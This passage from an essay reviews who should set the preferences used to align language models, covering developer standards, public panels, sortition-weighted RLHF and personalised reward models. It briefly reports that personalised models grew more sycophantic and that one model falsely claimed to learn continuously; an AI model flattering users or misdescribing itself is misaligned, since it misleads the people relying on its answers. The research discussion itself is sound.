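Coyne also describes the main objection to the developer's view, that it "risks elitism and paternalism" by giving power to an arbitrary few. A handful of employees would decide what much of the world may ask for and how the answers should sound.

One reply is that a developer can write a standard that directs the model to defer to users. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI stressed customisation and the freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", alongside guardrails against real harm. This answers much of the complaint about taste, since a user who dislikes a cheerful tone can ask for a different one. It answers less of the complaint about power, because OpenAI decides which restrictions are arbitrary. Users who object can try a competitor, but the landlord's tenant doesn't have that option.

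The charge of narrowness is easier to document. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters did not represent everyone whom the models would affect. The prompts had a similar bias, because they came from customers admitted off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The researchers did not claim that they, their raters or their customers were the right source of preferences. Coyne responds that if raters only extend the developer's judgement, complaints about their make-up miss the point, since a company would naturally pick people who think as it does. This response leaves the objection unanswered, because it then applies to the company instead of the raters.

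A better defence relies on something else that Coyne allows. If a developer wants its model to track an outside standard, such as medical fact or what a community finds offensive, it should choose raters who know that standard. OpenAI seems to have done this in part when it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. The question fits Coyne's exception because OpenAI's stated aim was to find raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Coyne treats it as a minor inconsistency, because OpenAI was looking for independent knowledge in raters it otherwise chose for agreement. The inconsistency lies more in the accompanying test, where a rater who noticed an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

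Coyne's sharpest criticism is that a developer might advertise its raters to the public as independent experts or as representatives of society while it still writes the instructions, removes dissenters and overrules decisions it dislikes. The raters then appear partly responsible for any harm, although the developer has kept most of the control. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from earlier work on technology and agency.

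The criticism applies to misdescription, so a company can avoid it by describing its choices as its own, as Anthropic does when it calls the constitution its vision for Claude and as OpenAI's researchers did in 2022. The risk of misdescription grows when a company invites outsiders to contribute to its specification, because their involvement can look like public approval. The test is whether the company could have refused their advice. Unless OpenAI agreed in advance to be bound by the feedback it received on the Model Spec, that feedback was evidence in Coyne's sense, and OpenAI alone is answerable for how it used it.

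## The case for a representative public

Supporters of a representative public hold that the developer of a widely used system should answer to a cross-section of the people it affects, including those who do not use it. On some questions, they want this group's decision to bind the developer even when the developer thinks it is mistaken.

### Who has standing to decide

The case for surveying a representative public is strongest for people whom a survey of users would miss, such as the tenant of a landlord who asks a chatbot for advice. Some questions about that advice, like how far the chatbot should help someone exploit a legal loophole, have no answer that an expert could look up. Coyne points out that reasonable people persistently disagree about some questions, and that no independent factual or social standard settles them. More evidence won't help, but the developer can't avoid these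 questions, because refusing to answer is also a choice.

A choice that governs replies to hundreds of millions of people is more like a public rule than a newspaper's house style. People who dislike a public rule have some reason to accept it if the procedure that produced it gave them an equal say. They have less reason to accept it if a company's staff chose it, even if the staff reasoned carefully and well.

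A decision can therefore be legitimate without being right. A jury's acquittal binds the court even if the defendant is guilty, and a retired judge who followed the trial in the newspapers has no standing to overrule it, even if she reached the correct verdict. The authority role that Coyne describes also depends on who the raters are, not on what they say.

To explain how people picked at random could have this standing, Coyne draws on philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot. Citizens' assemblies rely on the same idea. In 2004, for example, British Columbia asked 160 citizens, chosen largely by lot, to recommend a voting system, and later put their proposal to a referendum.

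A developer can also have more than one reason to heed a panel. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Coyne cites, likens political representatives to juries, whose verdicts people should follow both because they tend to be right and because the jurors are chosen at random. But a panel has no authority over facts, such as the safe dose of ibuprofen.

Raters with authority need almost the opposite treatment from InstructGPT's raters, whom OpenAI chose partly because they agreed with its researchers. Coyne would not score a panel's members against the developer's own answers. He also would not expect them to agree with one another, since they are setting a standard rather than looking for an existing one. The task's wording matters too, because asking whether the system should be able to produce a reply prompts raters to make a ruling instead of just giving an opinion on whether the reply is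 offensive.

Coyne argues that a panel can be independent even if the developer recruits it, pays it and writes its questions, just as governments create independent agencies, including some that supervise those governments. The comparison holds only if the developer then leaves the panel to work independently, and the projects below vary in how far the organisers did so.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

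In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the best-known attempt to let the public write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they replaced Anthropic's list of principles for Claude with one that members of the public had proposed and voted on. The paper cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that the aim of alignment should be to find principles that people widely consider fair, rather than the true moral theory.

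The team recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers first supplied 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they judged irrelevant, which left 275. For instance, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

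To choose among the rest, Huang and colleagues sorted participants by their voting patterns into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement, but only half of the smaller group does. More than 80% of participants support it, yet its score is only 0.5. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723, which gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list. Since neither group's agreement rate can exceed 1, at least 72.3% of each group had to agree with a statement for it to be included. After merging similar statements, the researchers had a constitution of 75 principles.

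*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The formula is stricter than a simple majority, but part of the objection still holds. It protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form their own group. If a religious minority made up 2% of participants and was spread across both groups, its members could unanimously oppose a principle without affecting the outcome.

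Seeking consensus had another drawback, because it excluded statements on which the groups disagreed. One would have put the common good above individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles. The public therefore supplied rules mainly where people already agreed, although Coyne thinks authority is most useful where they don't.

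The sample was also less representative than its quotas suggest. The researchers invited only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted poor submissions. The filter was understandable, but it excluded many of the people whom neither users nor developers represent.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human comparisons, so the constitutions governed only harmlessness training.

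The two models scored almost identically on general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out relevant facts. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness but rated the standard model slightly more harmless. The margin was equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons and was only just statistically significant.

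The models also differed in what they would discuss. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model answered no and explained the evidence, while the standard model replied that it had no view. The public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, probably because the public had approved a principle favouring the "least scary" response. Two of the researchers wrote prompts like these to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

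A widely approved principle can produce a bad answer. The public's constitution favoured responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously and became smarter with more data. The standard model replied, more accurately, that its training had fixed its knowledge. The voters had endorsed an attractive trait without seeing what it would lead a chatbot to claim about itself. For this reason, Huang and colleagues later suggested showing participants examples of model behaviour.

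### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before its February 2025 revision of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

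Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure doesn't show that the public endorses the Model Spec, because participants never read it. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model doing the ranking was also trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

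OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether those reasons supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that participants would want the system to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI didn't show the participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have approved.

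OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It said it was less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules in the Model Spec, especially those that apply to its whole platform. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI revised its guidelines on generating political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, says the revision concerned content for a broad audience. LLMBase also reports that OpenAI did not adopt a request to allow political content tailored to individuals, because of the risk of targeting, and deferred a request to allow erotica for consenting adults.

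Those two requests fall in areas where participants disagreed with the Model Spec most. OpenAI therefore kept its own judgement on at least some of the disputes that a binding panel would have settled. Its reasons had merit, since people ranking single answers had no reason to consider the possible effects of mass political persuasion. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that it is investing in this kind of public feedback to help keep humanity in control of AI.

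### Choosing raters by lottery

Both projects asked the public about principles or a written specification. Another approach is to change whose comparisons go into training. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, using sortition, or selection by lot. They used PRISM, which records raters' demographics, and aimed to make its rater pool resemble the US adult population.

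They first set quotas that required a panel to match the US population on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share could be up to a tenth above or below its target, so a group making up half the population could fill between 45% and 55% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. Each quota covered only one attribute, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of over-65s but too few women over 65.

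Many panels can satisfy the same quotas, so Sana and colleagues chose among them by lottery. A rater's inclusion probability is her chance of being on the chosen panel. The lottery makes the smallest inclusion probability as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. It also gives equal chances to raters with the same attributes.

Suppose an organiser must choose one man and one woman from a pool of four men and two women. If all eight possible pairs are equally likely, each woman has a 1/2 chance of selection and each man has a 1/4 chance. The six probabilities add up to 2, the size of the panel. The women have better odds because there are fewer of them for the same number of places.

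Sana and colleagues used this lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the Soft Panel, they kept every rater but weighted each by her inclusion probability. If k is the size of the panel, πᵢ is rater i's inclusion probability and Lᵢ is the average training penalty on her comparisons, then

Hard Panel penalty = (1/k) × the sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members

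Soft Panel penalty = (1/k) × the sum of πᵢLᵢ over all raters

The Soft Panel penalty is the average of the Hard Panel penalty over every panel the lottery might draw. In the small example, each woman would have a weight of 1/4 and each man 1/8, so the two groups each have half the total influence.

The researchers trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using DPO. They compared the two panels with the full pool and with a subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of US raters.

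| Training data | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 |

The test used the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a new order each time. The Hard Panel's model beat the full pool's in 61.8% of comparisons and the US subset's in 57.6%. The Soft Panel's model beat the full pool's in only 52.0% (95% interval, 50.6% to 53.4%). The models finished in the same order under six ways of combining the rankings, and again when the team repeated the experiment with smaller Llama models.

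### How much of the gain came from representation

Sana and colleagues' own formulas cast doubt on their conclusion that demographically representative feedback moves a model towards the values of a representative public. The Hard and Soft Panels have the same demographic target, yet against the full pool the Hard Panel scored 11.8 percentage points above an even split and the Soft Panel scored 2 points above. Something other than the target must explain most of the difference.

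Chance could explain part of the result. The researchers drew a single Hard Panel for their main experiment, and those 145 people may have been unusually careful or held views unusually close to the test's principles. The published intervals account for variation in the questions and rankings, but not for the possibility that another draw would have produced a worse panel.

The size of the dataset is another possible explanation. The Hard Panel had about a tenth as many comparisons as the full pool, but every model trained for the same number of steps. The Hard Panel's model therefore saw each comparison about 20 times, while the full pool's saw each one twice. The two models trained on small datasets also came first and second. To check whether this was because they had changed more during training, Sana and colleagues retrained them for fewer steps to make the changes equal. The order stayed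 the same and the gaps narrowed slightly. That makes extra training a less likely explanation, but the retrained models still saw each comparison about 12 times. A better control would be several random panels of 145 raters chosen without quotas.

Even the Soft Panel's small advantage has a second possible source. Both panel methods average each rater's comparisons before combining raters, so a prolific rater counts no more than an occasional one with the same weight. Training on the full pool counts every comparison equally, which gives prolific raters more influence. As with ChatGPT's heavy users, this difference can change the result even if the demographics stay the same.

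The test also used an American standard for panels meant to resemble the American public. That was sensible, but only 56 of the Hard Panel's 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 from the United Kingdom. A married Protestant in Leeds could fill a place meant to reflect married people and Protestants in Ohio. If closeness to the American public explained the result, the US subset would have been a strong candidate to win, but it lost to the Hard Panel. Many of the principles, such as being honest or avoiding threats, would also appeal to people almost anywhere.

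GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. It ranked the answers to each question five times, and the rankings largely agreed. This shows that it was consistent, but not that Americans would rank the answers the same way. Longer answers won 53.7% of comparisons, so length gave them little advantage. Sana and colleagues call for human judges in future work. The experiment shows that developers can apply quotas to comparisons they already have, but it gives only weak evidence that demographic balance caused the better scores.

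### Which public, and what it agreed to

Even if a lottery is perfect, someone must decide which population it should represent. Huang and colleagues asked Americans, and OpenAI's participants came from many countries but all read English. A panel of 1,000 that matched the world's population would include about 40 Americans and perhaps one person from Portugal. The Portuguese would have almost no say if that panel decided by majority, and none if an American panel decided for everyone.

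The best reply is to consult the people each question most affects. Americans have the strongest claim to decide how chatbots discuss American elections, while advice on renting in Lisbon matters mostly to people who live there. OpenAI has suggested that it could eventually define several sets of default behaviour reflecting different values. Coyne notes that small minorities may also deserve more influence than their numbers would give them. But a world panel seems right for rules whose effects cross borders, such as how far a model should assist with research on dangerous viruses, even though it would be difficult to recruit.

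PRISM's raters scored their own conversations with language models, and they couldn't have known that researchers would later put some of them on a panel representing the American public. Jurors don't usually volunteer, but they know that they are jurors, hear the evidence and discuss it before deciding. Huang and colleagues told their participants that they were helping to choose rules for a chatbot, but the participants only voted and submitted statements, and the researchers list deliberation among the improvements they would make. Sortition after the fact can correct a lopsided sample, but it gives the developer evidence about opinion, not a decision by people who accepted responsibility for making one.

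Some critics doubt that AI needs this kind of democracy, and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes it in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). An opponent could argue that elected legislatures already have better democratic credentials than a panel of a thousand strangers, and that a private company doesn't need public permission to decide what its product says. Panels also cost money and take time, and people who have time to take part may differ from those who don't.

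These are good reasons not to hold a panel on minor questions such as emoji use, but they have less force for decisions with large effects on outsiders. A legislature can forbid a chatbot to help with fraud, but it is unlikely to rule on every disputed kind of political or legal advice. Until it does, the company's employees will decide. A panel could decide such questions within the law, and a legislature could overrule it. Coyne limits the claim to high-impact decisions and makes it depend on whether the calls to democratise AI are well founded.

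OpenAI's survey left the company free to ignore the public. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the survey's limitations, but the reason it gives is that people may find the automated steps hard to interpret. A company would still be unwise to promise to obey people who have judged a few answers in isolation and heard nothing about the wider risks.

A company could instead explain those risks to a panel, give it time to deliberate, and promise beforehand to follow its decision within stated limits. A judge similarly explains the law to jurors before they deliberate. The company would have to publish the limits before it saw the panel's decision, so that outsiders could tell whether it had kept its promise.

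## The case for a separate reward for each user

Surveying users, following a company's policy and convening a panel all produce one standard for everybody, which is unnecessary for many qualities of an answer. If one person likes emojis and another likes a single dry line, a chatbot can give each of them what they want. Supporters of personalised reward models think developers should do this wherever preferences legitimately differ, by scoring the answers each user gets according to that user's own judgements.

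*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of the audience prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints the other 49% every time. If it varies its answers in proportion to their support, it disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that can identify the user can do better than either approach.

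How much a separate reward for each user helps depends on why choices differ. Suppose half of all users choose long answers 90% of the time, and the other half choose them 10% of the time. Long answers then win half of all comparisons, so a system with one reward for everyone gives users the answer they prefer only half the time, while a system with a separate reward for each user does so 90% of the time. But if every user chooses long answers at random half the time, long answers still win half of all comparisons, and separate rewards don't help.

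*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* adds a fairness argument. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a shared reward favours directness, and the 40% get worse service. These losses accumulate across the qualities of an answer. With three unrelated qualities, each splitting people 60 to 40, only about 22% of users would be in the majority on all three. The paper argues that personalisation would help people with minority preferences without making the service worse for anyone else, and would let people define their own preferences instead of having to accept other people's.

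Shared reward models aren't neutral between users. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, point out that about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and regard models trained this way as already personalised to their raters.

### Shared features and personal weights

Training a full reward model for each user would take far more comparisons than most people would ever make. Barreto and colleagues avoid this by splitting the reward model into a large part that everyone shares and a small part for each person. The shared part turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called features, written φ. The personal part is a list of weights, w, recording how much that person likes or dislikes each feature. The score is the sum of the features multiplied by the weights:

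r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The developer collects comparisons in the usual way but keeps an anonymous label showing which rater made each one. The developer then fits the features and every rater's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry formula with each rater's own scores. Nobody has to name the features or explain their choices. A new user makes a few comparisons, and the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only her weights, which is a simple statistical problem with well-understood solutions.

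Suppose there are just two features, detail and brevity. Answer A has values (0.9, 0.2) and answer B has (0.3, 0.8). A user with weights (2, 1) gives A a score of 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0.

| Weights on detail and brevity | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| First user (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Second user (1, 2) | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Their average (1.5, 1.5) | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Each user's favourite answer leads by 0.6, so under the Bradley–Terry formula they would choose it about 65% of the time. Averaging the users' weights produces a tie, so a shared reward model would score the two answers equally.

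A developer could work out a new user's weights from her choices between answers like A and B. A has 0.6 more detail than B and 0.6 less brevity, so the gap between their scores is 0.6 × (w₁ − w₂). If she chooses A in about 65% of such comparisons, her weight on detail is 1 higher than her weight on brevity. Weights of (2, 1) and (5, 4) would both fit. To tell them apart, the developer has to show her other pairs, such as one in which the first answer is both more detailed and better organised for quick reading.

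Once the developer has a user's weights, the system can write several answers and show her the one with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues also point to existing methods for adjusting a language model's behaviour directly to a new set of weights.

### More raters or more comparisons from each

Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population of users. If m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each, the main term of the bound is proportional to

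√((variation within users / n + variation between users) / m)

"Variation" here means variation in the model's error. Collecting more comparisons from each rater reduces only the first kind. With only ten raters, the model may predict that group unusually well or badly, however many comparisons they make. Adding raters reduces both kinds, and the bound shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows.

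Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 comparisons and the two kinds of variation are equal. The main term is smallest with 1,000 raters making one comparison each. It is about 2.3 times as large with 100 raters making ten each, and about seven times as large with ten raters making 100 each. This assumes the developer draws raters at random from the people who will use the system. A thousand raters from one city would not give the same assurance about users elsewhere.

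Collecting only one comparison from each rater would also let almost any features of a personalised reward model fit the data, because training could give each rater weights that explained her one choice. To discover which features distinguish people, a developer needs several comparisons from each of many raters. Barreto and colleagues present the bound as a guide to such trade-offs and accept that having many raters with few comparisons each may not be feasible. Their analysis also shows that where everyone agrees, as they should about a safe dose of ibuprofen, separate weights bring no benefit and may require more data.

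### Artificial users and real ones

To test the method, Barreto and colleagues created artificial users and gave each one a like or dislike for each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length and its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different users. Some of these users ranked about 61,000 pairs of answers for training, and the team tried to predict the choices of 500 others.

Given ten comparisons from a new user, the reward-features model predicted about 70% of that user's choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than guessing. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each user did not improve on the unchanged model. The ordinary model had learned its features without information about which rater made which choice, and those features seem not to capture the differences between users. In another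 test, each reward model chose among up to 40 answers, and the artificial users preferred the personalised model's choices more often than the ordinary model's.

These users suited the method unusually well, because each one added up its likes and dislikes in the same way as the formula, and its preferences never changed. The team also ran a test, again without human participants, in which publicly available reward models stood in for users. The personalised model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but the team had first removed pairs on which nearly all the reward models agreed.

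In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation on the people it was meant for, bringing back 530 participants who had scored conversations for PRISM two years earlier. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. The first had learned a short code for each participant, built from shared components with personal weights, much as in the reward-features method. The second was trained on everyone's preferences together. The third was Meta's ordinary model, and the fourth was an ordinary model whose instructions included a description of the participant.

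| Version | Favourite after first reply | Rating out of 100, relative to ordinary model | Weekly price people would pay, relative to ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Training on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training, which treats all users alike, accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal version was rated about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, but when participants ranked the four versions after full conversations, the difference between the two trained versions was not statistically significant. The position paper argues that people who seem satisfied with a shared model may not know what they are missing, because they have nothing to compare it with. These participants could compare the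 versions, and most would have lost little by using the pooled one.

This may be partly because pooled training can still tailor a model's replies, by teaching it what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like, as in the earlier example of Portuguese pensions. But the personal version kept an advantage over the ordinary model after Kirk and colleagues allowed for its longer replies, while the pooled version's advantage shrank more. Both trained versions were also more sycophantic, so some of what participants rewarded may not have been good for them.

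The fourth version is weaker evidence against describing users in a prompt, because its shorter replies account for much of its low score and the researchers used fairly small models without refining the prompts. They also had GPT-4o imitate each participant. Given a participant's actual conversations, it identified their favourite of the four versions 40% of the time, while the participant's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users can therefore be a poor guide to whether personalisation works for a particular person.

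### What people say and what they reward

Personalising a reward would be much easier if people could describe what they want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM to find out how closely such descriptions match people's ratings. Before their conversations, 1,396 participants said how important seven attributes were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 replies, up to four for each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare replies to the same request.

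Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey didn't ask about it. A reply one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100. Lists and headings were associated with ratings about two points higher, and refusal and disclaimer language with ratings about two points lower. PRISM had instructed its models to keep replies under 50 words, so people may have been rewarding a second useful sentence, and the result doesn't show that they would prefer much longer replies.

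Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who called an attribute important gave it more weight in their ratings. When they measured attributes from the text, for example by counting cautionary phrases as a sign of safety, stated priorities made no detectable difference on average. Stated priorities did make a difference when the researchers instead measured attributes by other participants' opinions of the model that had written the reply. People who put factuality first gave relatively high ratings to models that others found factual. Their stated priorities therefore contained information, though not about the features that a program could easily count.

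Participants' concrete requests predicted how much weight they gave length in their ratings, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even in later conversations, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. Asking users "How long should answers be?" on a settings page may therefore help more than asking how much they value helpfulness.

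The study also found lasting differences between people. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If individual weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter replies, other things being equal. A shared reward model would serve those people badly, but the researchers could not reliably tell who they were. When they estimated each person's weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.02.

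Personal information therefore did little to help predict choices. A shared model put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. The most useful personal information, which came from people's comments on other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Adding a person's own feature weights made no detectable difference, and adding demographics and experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. A better shared model, without personal information, was 1.11 points more accurate than the first.

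When one of a participant's six conversations is held out for testing, five remain for fitting her weights. With four replies in each, they give 30 pairs, the same number that Barreto and colleagues used for some of their artificial users, though pairs that share a prompt are less informative than separate ones. The contrast in results suggests that real people are much harder to fit than users who follow a formula. The method might do better with learned features, since Chen and colleagues chose theirs by hand, while Barreto and colleagues found that a model needs to learn its features from raters it can tell apart. It might also do better with more data, since someone who uses a chatbot every day provides far more evidence than six short conversations do. Nobody has yet shown with real users how much either change would help.

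### When the user states the preference

Another alternative to personal weights is to keep a shared reward model and let users state their preferences in each request. The reward model then has to pick out the answer that fits. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on this task. They had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, differing in formality, length, technical difficulty, objectivity and structure, and then write a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition suited a terse, formal answer, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop suited a long, casual one.

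The best reward model preferred the matching answer in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When models had to pick the matching answer out of all four, the best scored 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li also worded each request in three ways. The model that scored best on pairs ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time, and the model that scored best on sets of four did so only 16% of the time. A user who rephrased a request might therefore get a different kind of answer.

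These failures weaken the suggestion that a shared reward model can already serve any user who states her preferences. They are less useful as evidence for personal weights, because the test didn't use any user's history. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the examples. The benchmark also covers only style in English, not values or cultural background. An obvious remedy would be to train shared reward models on more examples of stated preferences, which would be simpler than keeping a record of every user.

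### Data, privacy and closed circles

The position paper treats the shortage of data per user as a solvable engineering problem. It cites methods that adapt to a person from a few examples, a system that runs thousands of small personal adjustments on one graphics processor, and gains of 15 to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. Developers can start new users on shared weights, and developers with too little data could fit rewards to groups of similar people instead. The PRISM researchers had the ratings but still struggled to learn individual tastes from them, which suggests that the cost of computing is not the main difficulty.

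Collecting more ratings also takes effort from users. Kirk and colleagues warn in *Personalisation within bounds* that this could become unpaid work for the company's benefit, and that the people the default model serves badly may have to do the most of it. But many preferences seem to last, so users might not have to start again very often. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the description of a good AI they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences.

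A personal reward also requires a record of the person. The position paper notes that apparently harmless preferences can reveal political views, health and finances. It recommends collecting as little data as possible and letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned. Reward features would help with part of this, since each user's weights are few and a developer could fit them away from the central servers. But the features emerge from training without labels, and a user would struggle to correct her weight on a feature if nobody can tell her what it measures. Participants in PRISM-X were more comfortable with methods that asked them for ratings or stated preferences (an average score of 74 out of 100) than with methods that inferred preferences from things like their chat history or psychology (53).

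Personalisation may also reinforce what people already think, because users can only rate what they see. If a system infers early on that someone likes short answers that agree with her, it may stop showing her anything else, and her later ratings can't show that she would have enjoyed an argument. The position paper argues that shared models narrow opinion too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a disputed question. It proposes requiring a variety of viewpoints, noting that many people don't want to live in a filter bubble. A system could provide variety to those who want it, but someone else would have to impose it on users who prefer the bubble.

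The most serious objection to separate rewards is that they could harm other people, such as the landlord's tenant. A shared reward model would at least include the judgements of some tenants if they were among the raters. A separate reward fitted to the landlord's choices gives tenants no influence on the score, and better data about the landlord would make this problem worse.

### Who sets the limits

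Supporters of personalisation generally accept that it needs limits. The position paper divides the qualities of an answer by whom they affect. Tone, length and format mainly affect the user, so she should decide them. Factual accuracy, safety information and harm to third parties should follow the same rules for everyone. The paper places value-laden topics and vulnerable users between these two groups, where a system may personalise its answers only with safeguards.

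Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose three tiers of control. National or international rules come first, and neither the company nor the user can change them. The company may then add its own restrictions or requirements, and users adapt the model within those limits. For the landlord, the law might forbid help with fraud, the company might require any advice on deposits to mention the tenant's rights, and he could ask for a cheerful tone.

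But a user's style preferences can conflict with safety rules. Suppose the person with the hangover likes brevity and has weights of (1, 2). Answer B is short because it leaves out the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen, which answer A includes. Barreto and colleagues suggest that developers could add features for agreed qualities such as safety. One such feature could equal 1 if the answer gives the maximum dose and 0 if it doesn't, with a weight, c, that users can't change. A now scores 1.3 + c and B still scores 1.9, so this user gets the short answer without the warning if c is below 0.6, and gets the warning whether or not she wants it if c is above 0.6.

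Somebody has to choose c for everyone, because a limit that users can set to zero doesn't limit them. Banning every answer without a dose would remove the need for c, but someone would still have to decide which questions the ban covers. The three tiers assign such choices to governments first and then to the company. In practice the company would usually decide, unless it had agreed to be bound by a panel. The position paper suggests that "transparent deliberation and contestable processes" could make the limits legitimate, which is again a reason to consult a representative public.

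## Whether disagreement between raters reflects values or error

Every argument for consulting varied raters, whether as users, panel members or individuals with their own rewards, assumes that their disagreements carry information. Two raters might disagree about a hangover joke because one grew up with an alcoholic parent, which tells the developer something about its audience. But they might also disagree because one had stopped reading carefully, in which case recruiting more kinds of people won't help. Even real differences are of little use if training doesn't pass them on to the model.

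Some researchers treat disagreement between raters as information, as Aroyo and colleagues did in DICES (2023), a dataset for evaluating chatbot safety. But disagreement is easy to find and shows very little on its own. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale. About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

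Raters who agreed about everything could produce nearly the same figure. Suppose three raters have the same opinion of each answer, but each chooses the matching point on a five-point scale only half the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. All three would choose the same point about 13% of the time, so they would appear to disagree on about 87% of answers.

How often raters disagree also depends on what they are judging. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compiled figures for four collections of online comments.

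| Dataset | Quality judged | Points on scale | Raters per comment | Comments with a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | Hate speech | 5 | 5.5 | 1.9% |
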